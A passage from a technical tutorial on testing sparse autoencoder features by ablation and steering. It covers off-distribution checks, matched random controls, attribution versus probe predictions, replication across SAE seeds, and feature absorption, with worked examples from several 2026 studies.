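| 45° | 0.71a | 0.50a | 0.50a |
| 60° | 1.00a | 0.50a | 0.87a |
| 80° | 2.88a | 0.50a | 2.84a |

At 80°, removing one of the two features makes the activation almost three times as long. Zeroing both would remove exactly $a v$. TopK training doesn't favour any angle here, since every angle gives zero error with two active features. A penalty on total feature activation would favour $\theta = 0$, because the two strengths add up to $a/\cos\theta$.

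Something similar happens in real dictionaries along the dominant direction that massive activations create. Delisle and Tan found that in most of the models they studied, SAEs reconstruct this direction with dozens of partly aligned features. They zeroed each of the 50 most important features in a GPT-2 SAE, one at a time, and the increases in loss added up to 4.83 nats. Removing only the part of each feature perpendicular to the dominant direction gave a total of 4.71 nats, while removing only the part along it gave 0.06. This is consistent with the damage coming mostly from perpendicular parts that no longer cancel. Across nine models, removing only the perpendicular parts produced 71% to 107% of the full effect.

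Delisle and Tan ran these ablations with the reconstruction substituted for the original activation. An error-preserving edit subtracts the same vector $z_i d_i$, so it would introduce the same sideways component.

Replacing a feature's activation with another positive value that it naturally takes is gentler than zeroing it, but doesn't always solve the problem. Delisle and Tan checked how many of the 50 most important features had a close match in an SAE from another training run. In GPT-2, the share was 5.5% when they ranked features by the effect of zeroing them and 83% when they drew other positive values instead. In Pythia-1.4B, it rose only from 6% to 27.5%.

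### Checks on the edited vector

**Length and cosine.** The check that takes the least compute is to compare the lengths of $x$ and $x'$ and calculate their cosine similarity. This detects very large clamps but doesn't account for which directions the model normally uses. In the 80° example, suppose the activation also has a perpendicular component of length $10a$. Zeroing one feature then lengthens the activation by only 4% and leaves a cosine similarity of 0.96, even if natural activations never vary along $u$. Zeroing a feature also moves the activation as far as doubling it does, but Giglemiani and colleagues report that Jack Lindsey found zeroing has a much larger effect on the model.

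**Mahalanobis distance.** This measure accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. With the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of clean activations, it is

$$D(x') = \sqrt{(x' - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x' - \mu)}$$

If natural activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, a step of 5 units from the mean is a distance of 0.5 standard deviations along the first axis and 5 along the second. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a library for studying reward models, which score answers during language model training. The library estimates the covariance from clean preference data and flags patched activations that are too far from the mean. A reasonable threshold for a feature test is the 99th percentile of the distances for held-out clean activations at the same layer.

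In a large model, a threshold on the total distance can miss large edits. If activations were Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, $D^2$ would average 4,096 with a standard deviation of 91, and its 99th percentile would be about 4,310. An edit to an activation with average $D^2$ would have to move it about 15 standard deviations along one direction to cross that percentile. The size of the edit alone, $\sqrt{\delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \delta}$, where $\delta = x' - x$, is therefore worth reporting too. As with covariance-matched noise, the researcher has to stop massive activations from dominating $\Sigma$.

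Mahalanobis distance also misses gaps inside the natural range. The plural feature from the earlier example is always 0 or 6 on those prompts, yet clamping it to its average of 3 brings the activation closer to $\mu$. The distance to the nearest natural activation, which Grant and colleagues also report, could detect that the edited activation falls in a gap, but only with enough samples of similar text.

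The researcher can increase the edit gradually by running the model on $x + t\delta$, with $t$ rising from 0 to slightly above 1. In the network with hidden units, the score for B1 stays at zero until $u_3$ switches on at $t = 2/3$, while the score for B2 rises steadily from the start. A late, abrupt change is therefore a warning sign, especially if it comes after the feature has passed its highest natural value. But natural computation has thresholds too, and leaving an ordinary activation plateau produces the same late, abrupt change.

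The output measure can also create a false threshold. Giglemiani and colleagues moved the final layer's activation in a straight line, just before the model converted it into predictions, and KL divergence still gave a step-like curve. Plotting the distance moved at the final layer alongside the KL divergence helps avoid this mistake.

**Re-encoding.** The researcher passes $x'$ through the SAE again and compares the result with the features of $x$. With a ReLU encoder, the edit changes the input to feature $j$'s ReLU by

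$$(c - z_i)\, w_j \cdot d_i$$

where $w_j$ is feature $j$'s row of the encoder matrix. Even a small overlap matters when the clamp is large. If $c - z_i$ is 80 and the overlap is 0.05, the input rises by 4, which may be enough to switch on an unrelated feature.

The researcher can also re-encode the edited activation and check the edited feature's new strength and the new reconstruction error. In Delisle and Tan's construction, the encoder responds only to the component along $v$. After the researcher zeroes $d_+$, re-encoding turns it back on at half its original strength, because half of $a v$ is still there. The entire component perpendicular to $v$ goes into the error, which rises from zero to $2.84a$ at 80°. Checking length, cosine and re-encoding together would make this case easy to detect.

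Re-encoding can miss problems because the encoder was trained on natural activations, and its output may be unreliable on an unnatural one. It also gives no direct information about hidden pathways in the later layers. Grant and colleagues suggest checking which ReLU units are active after the edit. In a language model with many thousands of neurons, some will be unusually active on any text, so the researcher should compare the number outside their normal range with the number on held-out natural prompts.

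The edited B2 would pass that check, because its hidden units are exactly those of A1. It fails another safeguard that Grant and colleagues propose, which is to move the edited vector to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. For both B1 and B2, this gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, which has a score of zero. Grant and colleagues take the B1 result as confirmation that divergence caused the change of answer. But this point is the average of A1 and A2, and the network doesn't classify it as A either. An effect may therefore disappear after projection because the projected vector is itself unnatural.

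### When divergence changes the conclusion

One can argue that every intervention leaves the natural distribution to some degree, so requiring natural activations would rule out all causal tests. On this view, divergence matters only if it changes the conclusion. Grant and colleagues largely agree, and stress that harm depends on the claim. A hidden pathway that produces the behaviour matters a great deal if the claim is that the model ordinarily uses the feature, but not if the claim is only that a clamp can make the model talk about a bridge. A researcher may even want to leave the natural range, for example to test whether a direction really has no effect.

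This reply seems right, but it leaves the researcher to work out whether the divergence caused the effect. Nadaf labels a far-off activation harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. These labels are useful for deciding what to check further, but they are unreliable as conclusions. Removing a feature that the model relies on should have a large effect, so a correct finding could be labeled pernicious. The method could also label a dormant change harmless, because such a change has no visible effect in the context tested. Nadaf calls the method a partial mitigation.

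Grant and colleagues offer a more direct procedure for cases where the behavioural null space defines what counts as harmless:

1. Find the natural activations of the target class that are nearest to the edited one.
2. Use principal component analysis to fit a flat surface through them, and project the edited activation onto it.
3. Subtract the projection from the edited activation to get the divergent part, $v$.
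4. Add $v$ to many natural activations and measure the largest change in the output.
5. Treat $v$ as harmless if this change is below a chosen tolerance.

For the edited B1, $v$ is $(0, 0, 0, -0.5)$. Adding $v$ to A2 raises the score from 0.5 to 1, so the procedure correctly classifies $v$ as harmful. But because the procedure tests $v$ on unedited activations, it could miss an effect that appears only in combination with the rest of the edit. It could also miss dormant changes that show up only in contexts outside the evaluation set. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to classify divergence for every claim.

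A researcher can also try to reproduce the result with a less divergent edit, such as setting the feature to its value on a closely matched prompt. If the effect stays about as large while the distance from natural activations shrinks, divergence probably doesn't explain it. If the effect disappears, the original result may have depended on divergence, or the gentler edit may have been too small to change the output.

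## Selecting features and setting controls

A dictionary has thousands or millions of features, so a researcher can test only some of them. Each measured effect also needs a comparison, because zeroing almost any active feature changes the output a little.

### Strong activation is a poor guide

Attribution appears to be a better guide to selecting features than activation on the prompt, and neither requires ablation to compute. Templeton and colleagues compared them on two prompts in Claude 3 Sonnet. One was the question about the capital of Kobe Bryant's state. The other was "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", where they measured the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". They zeroed each active feature in turn and found that the effect had a correlation of 0.12 with the feature's activation and about 0.81 with its attribution.

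Attribution is the same kind of gradient estimate that Marks and colleagues used to find circuits, applied here to zeroing a feature. If $m$ is the logit difference of interest, then

$$\text{attribution}_i = z_i\,\big(d_i \cdot \nabla_x m\big)$$

Zeroing a feature should lower $m$ by roughly the feature's attribution, which is its activation $z_i$ times the gradient of $m$ in the feature's direction. A feature with an activation of 20 and a gradient of 0.01 has an attribution of 0.2, while one with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.5 has an attribution of 1.

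On the Bryant prompt, eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with only three of the ten most active features. The Lakers feature was in the top five by ablation but ranked 70th by activation, and the California feature ranked 97th by activation. On the other prompt, several of the most active features responded to the start-of-text token. Of the rest, the second and third most active responded to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone". The sadness feature was in the top two by both attribution and ablation.

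Two prompts are a small sample, and some agreement between attribution and ablation is expected because attribution is a linear approximation of the effect of ablation. Activation is still useful for ruling out features that are inactive on the prompt.

### What observed activations leave undetermined

Researchers also look for features whose activations track a behaviour across many prompts, using correlations, differences between group averages, or linear probes (linear models that predict the output from activations). Guo, Li and Chen (2026) argue in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such evidence generally can't determine what an edit will do.

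They define the intervention attribution of an edit as its first-order effect, averaged over prompts:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(x) \cdot \nabla F(x)\big]$$

Here $x$ contains the activations at every position after the first, $\delta(x)$ is the edit, and $F$ is the log-probability of the answer. When the edit zeroes a feature, $\delta(x)$ is $-z_i d_i$ at each position, so $\alpha$ is the negative of the attribution used by Templeton and colleagues, summed over positions and averaged over prompts. When the edit adds a fixed vector, $\alpha$ is that vector's dot product with the average gradient.

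Observed activations may not show what an intervention will do. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the second is 1 on every prompt. The rest of the model might compute $F = x_1 + x_2$ or $G = x_1 - 3x_2 + 4$. Because the second coordinate never varies, both give $x_1 + 1$ on every prompt, and no statistic computed from these activations and outputs can distinguish them. But setting the second coordinate to zero lowers $F$ by 1 and raises $G$ by 3.

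Guo and colleagues prove this for a broad class of functions. If the average edit lies even partly outside the span of the differences between observed activations, the observations are compatible with any value of $\alpha$, positive or negative. With $n$ prompts, that span has at most $n-1$ dimensions. In their evaluation, each group of prompts with the same task, answer and length had at most 11 members, so the span had at most 10 dimensions, whereas GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions at a single position. Nearly all of a typical steering edit's length was outside the span.

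The theorem concerns what is logically possible. More prompts would widen the span, and a correlation might still be a good guess in a real model. But a probe can mislead even about directions that do vary. If two coordinates are always equal and the model uses only the second, a probe on the first has a slope of 1, even though editing the first has no effect.

If the prompts never varied a direction, anyone with access to the model's weights can still compute gradients to see how the output responds to it.

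### How gradients and probes compare in practice

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one residual-stream SAE per model. The eleven tasks included country capitals, antonyms and simple arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to choose features and another 1,755 to measure effects. All their edits kept the reconstruction error. The probe predicted the output from the feature's direction at the last token.

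The table gives the results for features chosen with FDFI, a feature-importance method that uses only activations and outputs. The second column compares the attribution of a one-unit step with the change the probe implies for that step. The other columns cover zeroing single features.

| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe's prediction (median) | Sign of effect correct, gradients | Sign of effect correct, probe | Probe predicts almost no effect but attribution doesn't |
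|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 4% |

The probe overstated the effect of a step by a factor of 20 to 35. It predicted the sign correctly only 17% to 35% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe predicts zero for any feature that is never active at the last token, even if the model uses it earlier in the prompt. Probes that averaged over positions mostly avoided this problem, but they still overstated the attribution in aggregate. The Llama figures for steps are less certain because they come from only 23 features and tasks.

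One example from Guo and colleagues uses Gemma-2-9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature that FDFI ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as long. They chose the example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how common the difference is.

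Gradients are reliable only for edits of limited size. When the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, attribution still had the correct sign for nearly every feature. At five times that size, the effect per unit differed from the attribution by more than half for most features. An attribution score therefore poorly predicts what a clamp at ten times the maximum will do, so the researcher has to run the edit to measure its effect.

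### Choosing on one set of prompts and testing on another

A researcher who ranks features by effect and reports the top feature's effect from the same prompts will overstate it. Suppose 1,000 features each have an average effect of zero, but sampling a limited set of prompts gives each estimate a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest estimate will typically be about 0.32, but the same feature's effect should average zero on new prompts.

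Guo and colleagues avoided this by choosing up to ten features per task on some prompts and ablating them together on others. For every model and task, the sets chosen by attribution had larger effects on the held-out prompts than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, even after adjusting for the length of the edit. Attribution did better than FDFI on average in three of the four models, but worse in Gemma-2-2B. Guo and colleagues planned the FDFI comparison after seeing their aggregate results, but before running it.

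In models with massive activations, choosing features by ablation effect also tends to favour the unstable features that Delisle and Tan found to reconstruct the dominant direction.

### Predicting side effects before steering

A researcher turning a feature up may also want to avoid features that disturb unrelated parts of the computation. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict these disturbances without running the edit. Duan sampled 300 features in each of four models and added one unit of each feature's decoder direction at the last token.

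Duan measured the stability and collateral spread of the result. Stability is the average cosine similarity between the change in the logits on each text and the average change over all texts. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the logits. The predictors included how close the feature's decoder direction is to those of other features, which features tend to be active with it, and how strongly its decoder direction directly affects the logits.

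A regression on these predictors ranked features better than firing rate or activation strength did. Averaged over eight measures, its rank correlation exceeded that of firing rate alone by 0.39 in GPT-2 small, 0.42 in Pythia-70M, 0.19 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.45 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Duan then ranked features held out from the regression and steered with them on new text. The table compares the features predicted to have clean effects with those predicted to have messy ones.

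| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral spread, clean and messy | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.68 and 0.71 | Stability |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 and 0.214 | 0.43 and 0.45 | Collateral spread |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 and 0.212 | 0.21 and 0.28 | Collateral spread |

The method seems useful for deciding which features to try first, but the differences are modest. The best single predictor of collateral spread also varied between models, from closeness to other decoder directions in GPT-2 small to direct effect on the logits in Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B. The experiments used small fixed additions, so they don't show that the same scores predict the side effects of zeroing a feature or clamping it to a very large value.

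### What each control rules out

If clamping the chosen feature has an effect on held-out prompts, the model may rely on that feature, but there are several other possible explanations, and each needs a different control.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Run the model on the reconstruction with no feature edited | Losing the reconstruction error changed the output |
| Zero a random feature with a similar firing rate and edit length | Removing any feature this common and this strong would do the same |
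| Add a random direction of the same length | Any step this long would do the same |
| Make the same edit on unrelated text | The edit disrupts the model in general |
| Repeat the test with SAEs trained from other random seeds | The result depends on one training run |

Edits that preserve the reconstruction error don't need the reconstruction-only run. None of these controls replaces a check for off-distribution activations, because a matched random edit may stay closer to the natural range than the feature edit does.

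### Building a matched random control

A random feature used as a control has to be active on the test prompts. If a dictionary has 10,000 features and 50 are active on a token, a feature drawn at random has a 99.5% chance of being inactive there. Zeroing an inactive feature does nothing, so even a tiny effect from the target feature looks large by comparison. Matching the target's overall firing rate helps but doesn't guarantee that the control is active on these prompts. The simplest solution is to draw the control from features that are active on the same tokens and choose one with a similar $z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$, which is the length of the edit.

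Close matching reduces the number of usable features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compares two groups of features whose average firing rates differ by 0.715 standard deviations. When matched features had to have firing rates within 5 percentile points of each other, the gap fell to 0.034, but only 55.2% of the first group had a partner. Allowing 20 points kept 86.2% of the first group and left a gap of 0.165. Matching on firing rate also does not control for the type of feature. If the target responds to a concept and most of the controls respond to punctuation, a difference between them may reflect the type of feature.

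Some tests ablate a set of features together. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses sets of 16 and compares them with random sets of the same size. Ablating the same number of features can still produce edits of different sizes. If the directions are perpendicular, 16 features of strength 5 add up to a vector of length 20, while 16 features of strength 1 add up to a vector of length 4. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore adds random features to the control set one at a time until their combined vector is about as long as the target's.

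*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses matched controls to test features associated with in-context learning, in which a language model works out a task from examples in its prompt. The experimenters zeroed these target features together at the last token and kept the reconstruction error. They compared this with zeroing each of 20 control sets, which had the same number of features as the target set and similar firing rates and strengths. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE design, zeroing the target features lowered accuracy by more than zeroing the control sets did on average.

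Beating the average control is a fairly weak standard, since about half of the controls may do so too. A stricter test is to count the controls whose effect is at least as large as the target's, and to pass the target only if there are none. With 20 controls, a target that is no different from them has a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of passing. Among 100 such targets, about five would pass by chance, so a large search needs more controls per feature.

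### Random directions and unrelated text

A random direction is easier to construct than a matched feature, but it is a weaker control because much of it lies in dimensions that have little effect on the later layers, as with the isotropic noise in Gurnee's experiment.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted the directions of three features at once in Llama-3.1-8B, each with a strength of 10. The combined vector was about 17.9 units long, because the three directions were almost perpendicular. To match that length, they also tested one of the features alone at 17.9 units, and five random directions at the same length. On prompts unrelated to the features, outputs broke down 20.8% of the time with the three features, 12.5% with the single feature, and never with the random directions.

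The length of the step therefore doesn't explain the damage. But the damage occurred on unrelated tasks, so it doesn't support the features' labels either. Someone who ran only the random-direction control on the target prompts might have mistaken general disruption for a specific effect.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures specificity in a small artificial model with known features by dividing the drop in the target's output by the average change in the other outputs. If the target falls by 2 units and the others change by 0.1 on average, the ratio is 20. A ratio near 1 means the edit affects the target about as much as it affects the other outputs on average.

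A good comparison text for zeroing a feature is one on which the feature is active but irrelevant to the next word. For a California feature, this could be a passage about California that breaks off in the middle of a common phrase. Most recipes would be a poor comparison because the feature is already inactive in them, so zeroing it leaves its value unchanged.

### An aircraft classifier

Sharma (2026) used both a reconstruction baseline and random features as controls in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. The model sorts photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Its last feature layer divides each image into a grid of 49 locations, and the SAE has 8,192 features. Sharma picked eight features that matched recognisable parts, such as landing gear and fuselage windows, and tested each on the 50 image patches where it was most active.

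The table gives the average drop in the correct family's score (logit). For the features, Sharma measured the drop from the reconstruction-only baseline. For blurring, the random control is another region of the same image.

| Intervention | Target | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the feature at its strongest location | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| Zero the feature at all 49 locations | 0.098 | 0.000 |
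| Blur the image patch | 0.478 | 0.080 |
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 1.074 |

Much of the difference between the first two rows probably comes from the model's design. After this layer, the classifier averages over all 49 locations, so a change at only one of them is divided by 49. A researcher who edited only the strongest location would have found almost no effect.

The controls for blurring are more informative than those for zeroing. Blurring a random region and its neighbours lowered the score by 1.074, so blurring any region of that size would produce roughly a quarter of the target's effect. For zeroing, Sharma compared each target with a randomly selected feature and doesn't describe matching the two for firing rate or strength. Many of the random features may have been inactive on the image, which would explain the zero effects. The comparison with the baseline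 still shows that the target features have some effect, but the random control adds little to that evidence.

Zeroing a feature had small effects and changed no predictions, even when Sharma zeroed it at all 49 locations. Sharma chose the eight features by hand because they looked clear, so they may not represent the rest of the dictionary.

### Removals in a neutrino model

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) used stricter controls in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*. Their model processes data from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that records flashes of light from neutrinos, and summarises each event in a vector of 256 numbers. One small network, the direction head, uses this vector to estimate where the neutrino came from. The researchers trained another, the uncertainty head, to predict how wrong that estimate is.

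In one study, researchers used separate sets of events to train the SAEs, find features, validate their labels and test their effects. They fixed the thresholds in advance and compared each feature removal with controls that had a similar firing rate. They trained four SAEs from different seeds and repeated the tests in each.

The clearest feature responds to bright events with little noise. Removing it increased the direction head's error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for the matched controls, and the effect stayed within 0.05° in all four SAEs. Replacing the whole vector with its average changed the predicted direction by about 56°, so the direction head seems to make almost no use of this feature.

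The uncertainty head gave the opposite result. Removing the same feature raised the predicted log error by 0.31, which multiplies one plus the predicted error in degrees by about 1.36. The increase was far larger than with the matched controls in all four SAEs. The direction of the change also fits the label, because a bright, clean event should be easier to reconstruct.

The removals followed procedure A. They left out the reconstruction error, and the formula for the uncertainty head compares the result with the original activation. The matched controls compensate for much of this procedure's weakness, because they involve the same replacement and so include the same damage from splicing in the reconstruction.

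Repeating the tests across seeds changed two conclusions that a single SAE would have suggested. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues removed the whole family of features associated with clean events, the direction head's output hardly changed with three of the SAEs but changed by about 10° with the fourth. In that SAE, the family included a feature that was essential for reconstructing the vector but failed the tests for representing clean events. Someone who had trained only that SAE could have concluded that the direction head relies on how clean an event is.

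The other case involved a feature for noisy events. Removing it lowered the predicted log error by 0.059 in the main SAE, but only by 0.011 and 0.015 in two others, both below the 0.02 threshold. The fourth SAE had no similar feature. Removing the whole family of noise-related features had an effect of about 0.09 in all four SAEs, so the information seems to matter even though the single feature isn't stable across SAEs.

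### Whether an ablation carries over to another SAE

Repeating a test in a second SAE requires finding the corresponding feature. The usual method pairs features whose decoder directions are most similar. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether ablating the paired feature has the same effect. The experiments used two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, with five SAEs for each. The ablations subtracted the feature from the original activation, so they kept the reconstruction error.

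Let $\delta$ be the change in the model's output from ablating a feature and $\delta'$ the change from ablating its match. Li calculates

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

over 500 images, and counts the ablation as carrying over if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. The difference between the two changes is then at most half as long as the first change.

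| Model and layer | Features in dictionary | Active features per token | Matched pairs that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% |

Each percentage covers 2,560 pairs. In one control, Li matched features to SAEs whose decoder directions had stayed random during training, and none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. In another, Li shuffled the matches among trained features, and none of 4,608 pairs passed. So not just any two features would pass. The share of pairs that passed was lowest for the SAEs with the most active features, but the settings also differ in model, layer and dictionary size, so the cause is unclear.

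Similar directions were not enough. In DINOv2's layer 6, 512 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both their encoder and decoder directions, but 208 of them failed. Two features can point the same way and be active on different parts of an image. Li therefore also compares what the two features add to the activations at the edited layer:

$$\epsilon_{layer} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two features' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions are identical and the strengths are equal, but $\rho$ is 0.6, the error is $1 + 1 - 1.2 = 0.8$, far above the limit.

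This comparison doesn't require running the later layers. It mispredicted the full test's result for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, while a rule using only encoder and decoder directions was wrong for 57 to 86. Li added the comparison after seeing the main results, but it also did better on a second sample of features. It is a good way to screen matches before repeating an ablation in another SAE, but it can't replace repeating the ablation. In one pair, the error was 0.178 at the edited layer and 0.451 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on images that Li had not used to find it.

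## What an effect or a null result shows about reliance

Suppose a researcher zeroes a feature labeled "plural subject", keeps the reconstruction error, and finds that the model's preference for "are" over "is" falls more than it does after zeroing any matched control feature. This is evidence that the output on those prompts depends on the contribution the edit removed, but it supports little beyond that. A null result would be even harder to interpret.

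### Matching the evidence to the claim

A large effect doesn't show that the label is right. A feature that responds to any word ending in "s" would also be active on "teachers", and zeroing it could also lower the preference for "are". Testing the feature on "children" (plural, no final "s") and "bus" (singular, final "s") would help show whether it responds to plurals or to the final "s". The effect also doesn't show what else the model uses to choose the verb.

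Turning up a feature shows only that the model can respond to its direction, so steering can have a strong effect even if the model doesn't rely on the feature.

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence by the claim it has to support. The table condenses their scale.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label describes the feature | Selected examples that activate it | The label predicts activation on new positive and negative examples | The label survives hard counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones |
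| The feature predicts an outcome | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on held-out data, compared with a baseline | Tests of generalization, calibration, confounding and data leakage |
| The feature has a role in the mechanism | Features active together, or an effect without adequate controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Prompts that vary only the relevant meaning, controls for the reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
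| Editing the feature controls a task | A few successful examples | Improvement over a baseline, with side effects measured | Matched baselines, and tests of robustness and persistence |

On this scale, a single ablation with the predicted effect is moderate evidence for a role in the mechanism. Keeping the reconstruction error and comparing "The teacher" with "The teachers" moves the evidence towards the last column, but the researcher would still need to test other pathways. Lamsiyah and colleagues apply the scale to individual claims, not whole papers. For example, they accept Marks and colleagues' agreement circuits as evidence of a role in the tested setting, and recommend testing whether the circuits carry over to other tasks and contexts.

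The scale is less useful for interpreting null results. Zeroing a feature can have no effect even though the model uses the concept, because part of the concept remains in the reconstruction error, a more specific feature represents it, several features share it, or later layers compensate for the loss.

### Part of the concept stays in the error

Take the activation $x = (3, 1, 1)$ again, with feature 1 pointing along the first coordinate and active at 2.5. The reconstruction is $(2.5, 1, 0)$ and the error is $(0.5, 0, 1)$. Suppose that the rest of the model computes $\max(0,\; x_1 + x_3 - 1)$ and that the first coordinate is zero on text without the concept.

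| Edit | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Zero feature 1 and keep the error | (0.5, 1, 1) | 0.5 |
| Remove the whole first coordinate | (0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| Remove only the concept's part of the error | (2.5, 1, 1) | 2.5 |
| Delete the whole error | (2.5, 1, 0) | 1.5 |

Zeroing the feature produces an effect of 2.5 out of a possible 3, a small underestimate. But the same leftover 0.5 can also produce a null result. If the later layers depend only on whether the first coordinate is above 0.4, zeroing the feature leaves that coordinate at 0.5 and their output doesn't change.

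One follow-up is to project out the direction. For a unit-length direction $u$, the edit is

$$x' = x - (u \cdot x)\,u$$

This removes the leftover along with any other features' contributions in that direction, so if the effect is larger than from zeroing the feature, the difference may not be due to the leftover. If text without the concept has a nonzero average component along $u$, setting the component to that average is a fairer test than setting it to zero.

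A more direct approach is to look for the concept in the reconstruction error. The researcher collects error vectors from prompts with and without the concept, trains a linear probe to distinguish them, and tests it on new prompts. If the probe does no better than chance, this suggests that the error contains little linearly readable information about the concept. High accuracy shows that the error contains this information, but doesn't show that later layers use it.

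To find out whether they use it, the researcher can ablate the error. Deleting the whole error is too crude, because in the table that lowers the output by 1.5, of which 1 comes from the third coordinate and is unrelated to the concept. A better edit removes only the error's component along the probe direction, or swaps in the error from a matched prompt without the concept. The researcher should then repeat the edit with the feature zeroed as well. In the table, the output falls by 0.5 when only the leftover is removed, by 2.5 when only the feature is zeroed, and by 3 when both are, which accounts for the whole effect. In a real model, the two separate drops may not add up to the combined drop.

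### A more specific feature absorbs the concept

A concept can also be missing from its own feature when the reconstruction is perfect. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe this problem using features for the first letter of a word. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for the word "short", both of length one and perpendicular to each other. Whenever $f_2$ is present, $f_1$ is too. Suppose the SAE has a general and a specific feature, with these encoder rows $w$ and decoder directions $d$:

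$$w_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1$$

$$w_2 = f_2, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

The number $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the general direction that the specific feature has absorbed. On another word starting with S, the activation is $f_1$, only the general feature is active, and the reconstruction is $f_1$. On "short", the activation is $f_1 + f_2$. The encoder gives the general feature a strength of $1 - \delta$ and the specific feature a strength of 1, so the reconstruction is

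$$(1 - \delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The error is zero for every value of $\delta$, but the total feature activation on "short" is $2 - \delta$, so the sparsity penalty is lowest at full absorption, $\delta = 1$. This calculation assumes that decoder directions can have any length. If training fixes their length at one, the total is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which still falls from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1.

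With full absorption, the general feature is inactive on "short", so zeroing it there does nothing. There is no reconstruction error in this case, so keeping the error makes no difference. Zeroing the specific feature removes both the word and its first letter, which could look like evidence that the model stores spelling only word by word.

Chanin and colleagues found a case like this in Gemma-2-2B. Their prompts gave examples such as "mirth has the first letter: M" and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters, and kept the SAE's reconstruction error. At layer 3, one feature was active on most words starting with S but not on "short". A feature for variants of "short" was active instead, and zeroing it had by far the largest effect.

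The decoder direction of the "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general feature's. But its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe direction. To check that this component caused the effect, Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from the feature's decoder direction and repeated the ablation. With $p$ as the unit-length probe direction, the edit then subtracts only

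$$z_i\,\big[d_i - (d_i \cdot p)\,p\big]$$

The effect was no longer significant. The "short" feature had mattered on this task because it carried the first letter.

They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature is completely off and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. Absorption can also be partial. In a small artificial example where both concepts had a true strength of 1, the SAE gave the general feature a strength of 0.22. Zeroing that feature removes only about a fifth of the concept, and checking that the feature is active would not reveal the problem.

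A researcher can look for absorption by training a probe on the full activations and listing the tokens where the probe detects the concept but the feature is off or unusually weak. On those tokens, zeroing each active feature in turn shows which one carries the concept. Projecting the probe direction out of the whole activation tests the concept itself better than zeroing that feature does, because it leaves most of the word's other content in place.

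The edit has to be at the right position, as with the plural feature on "teachers". Chanin and colleagues could no longer measure absorption at the word itself past layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention had already copied the letter information to the last token.

### Matching the right direction without activating

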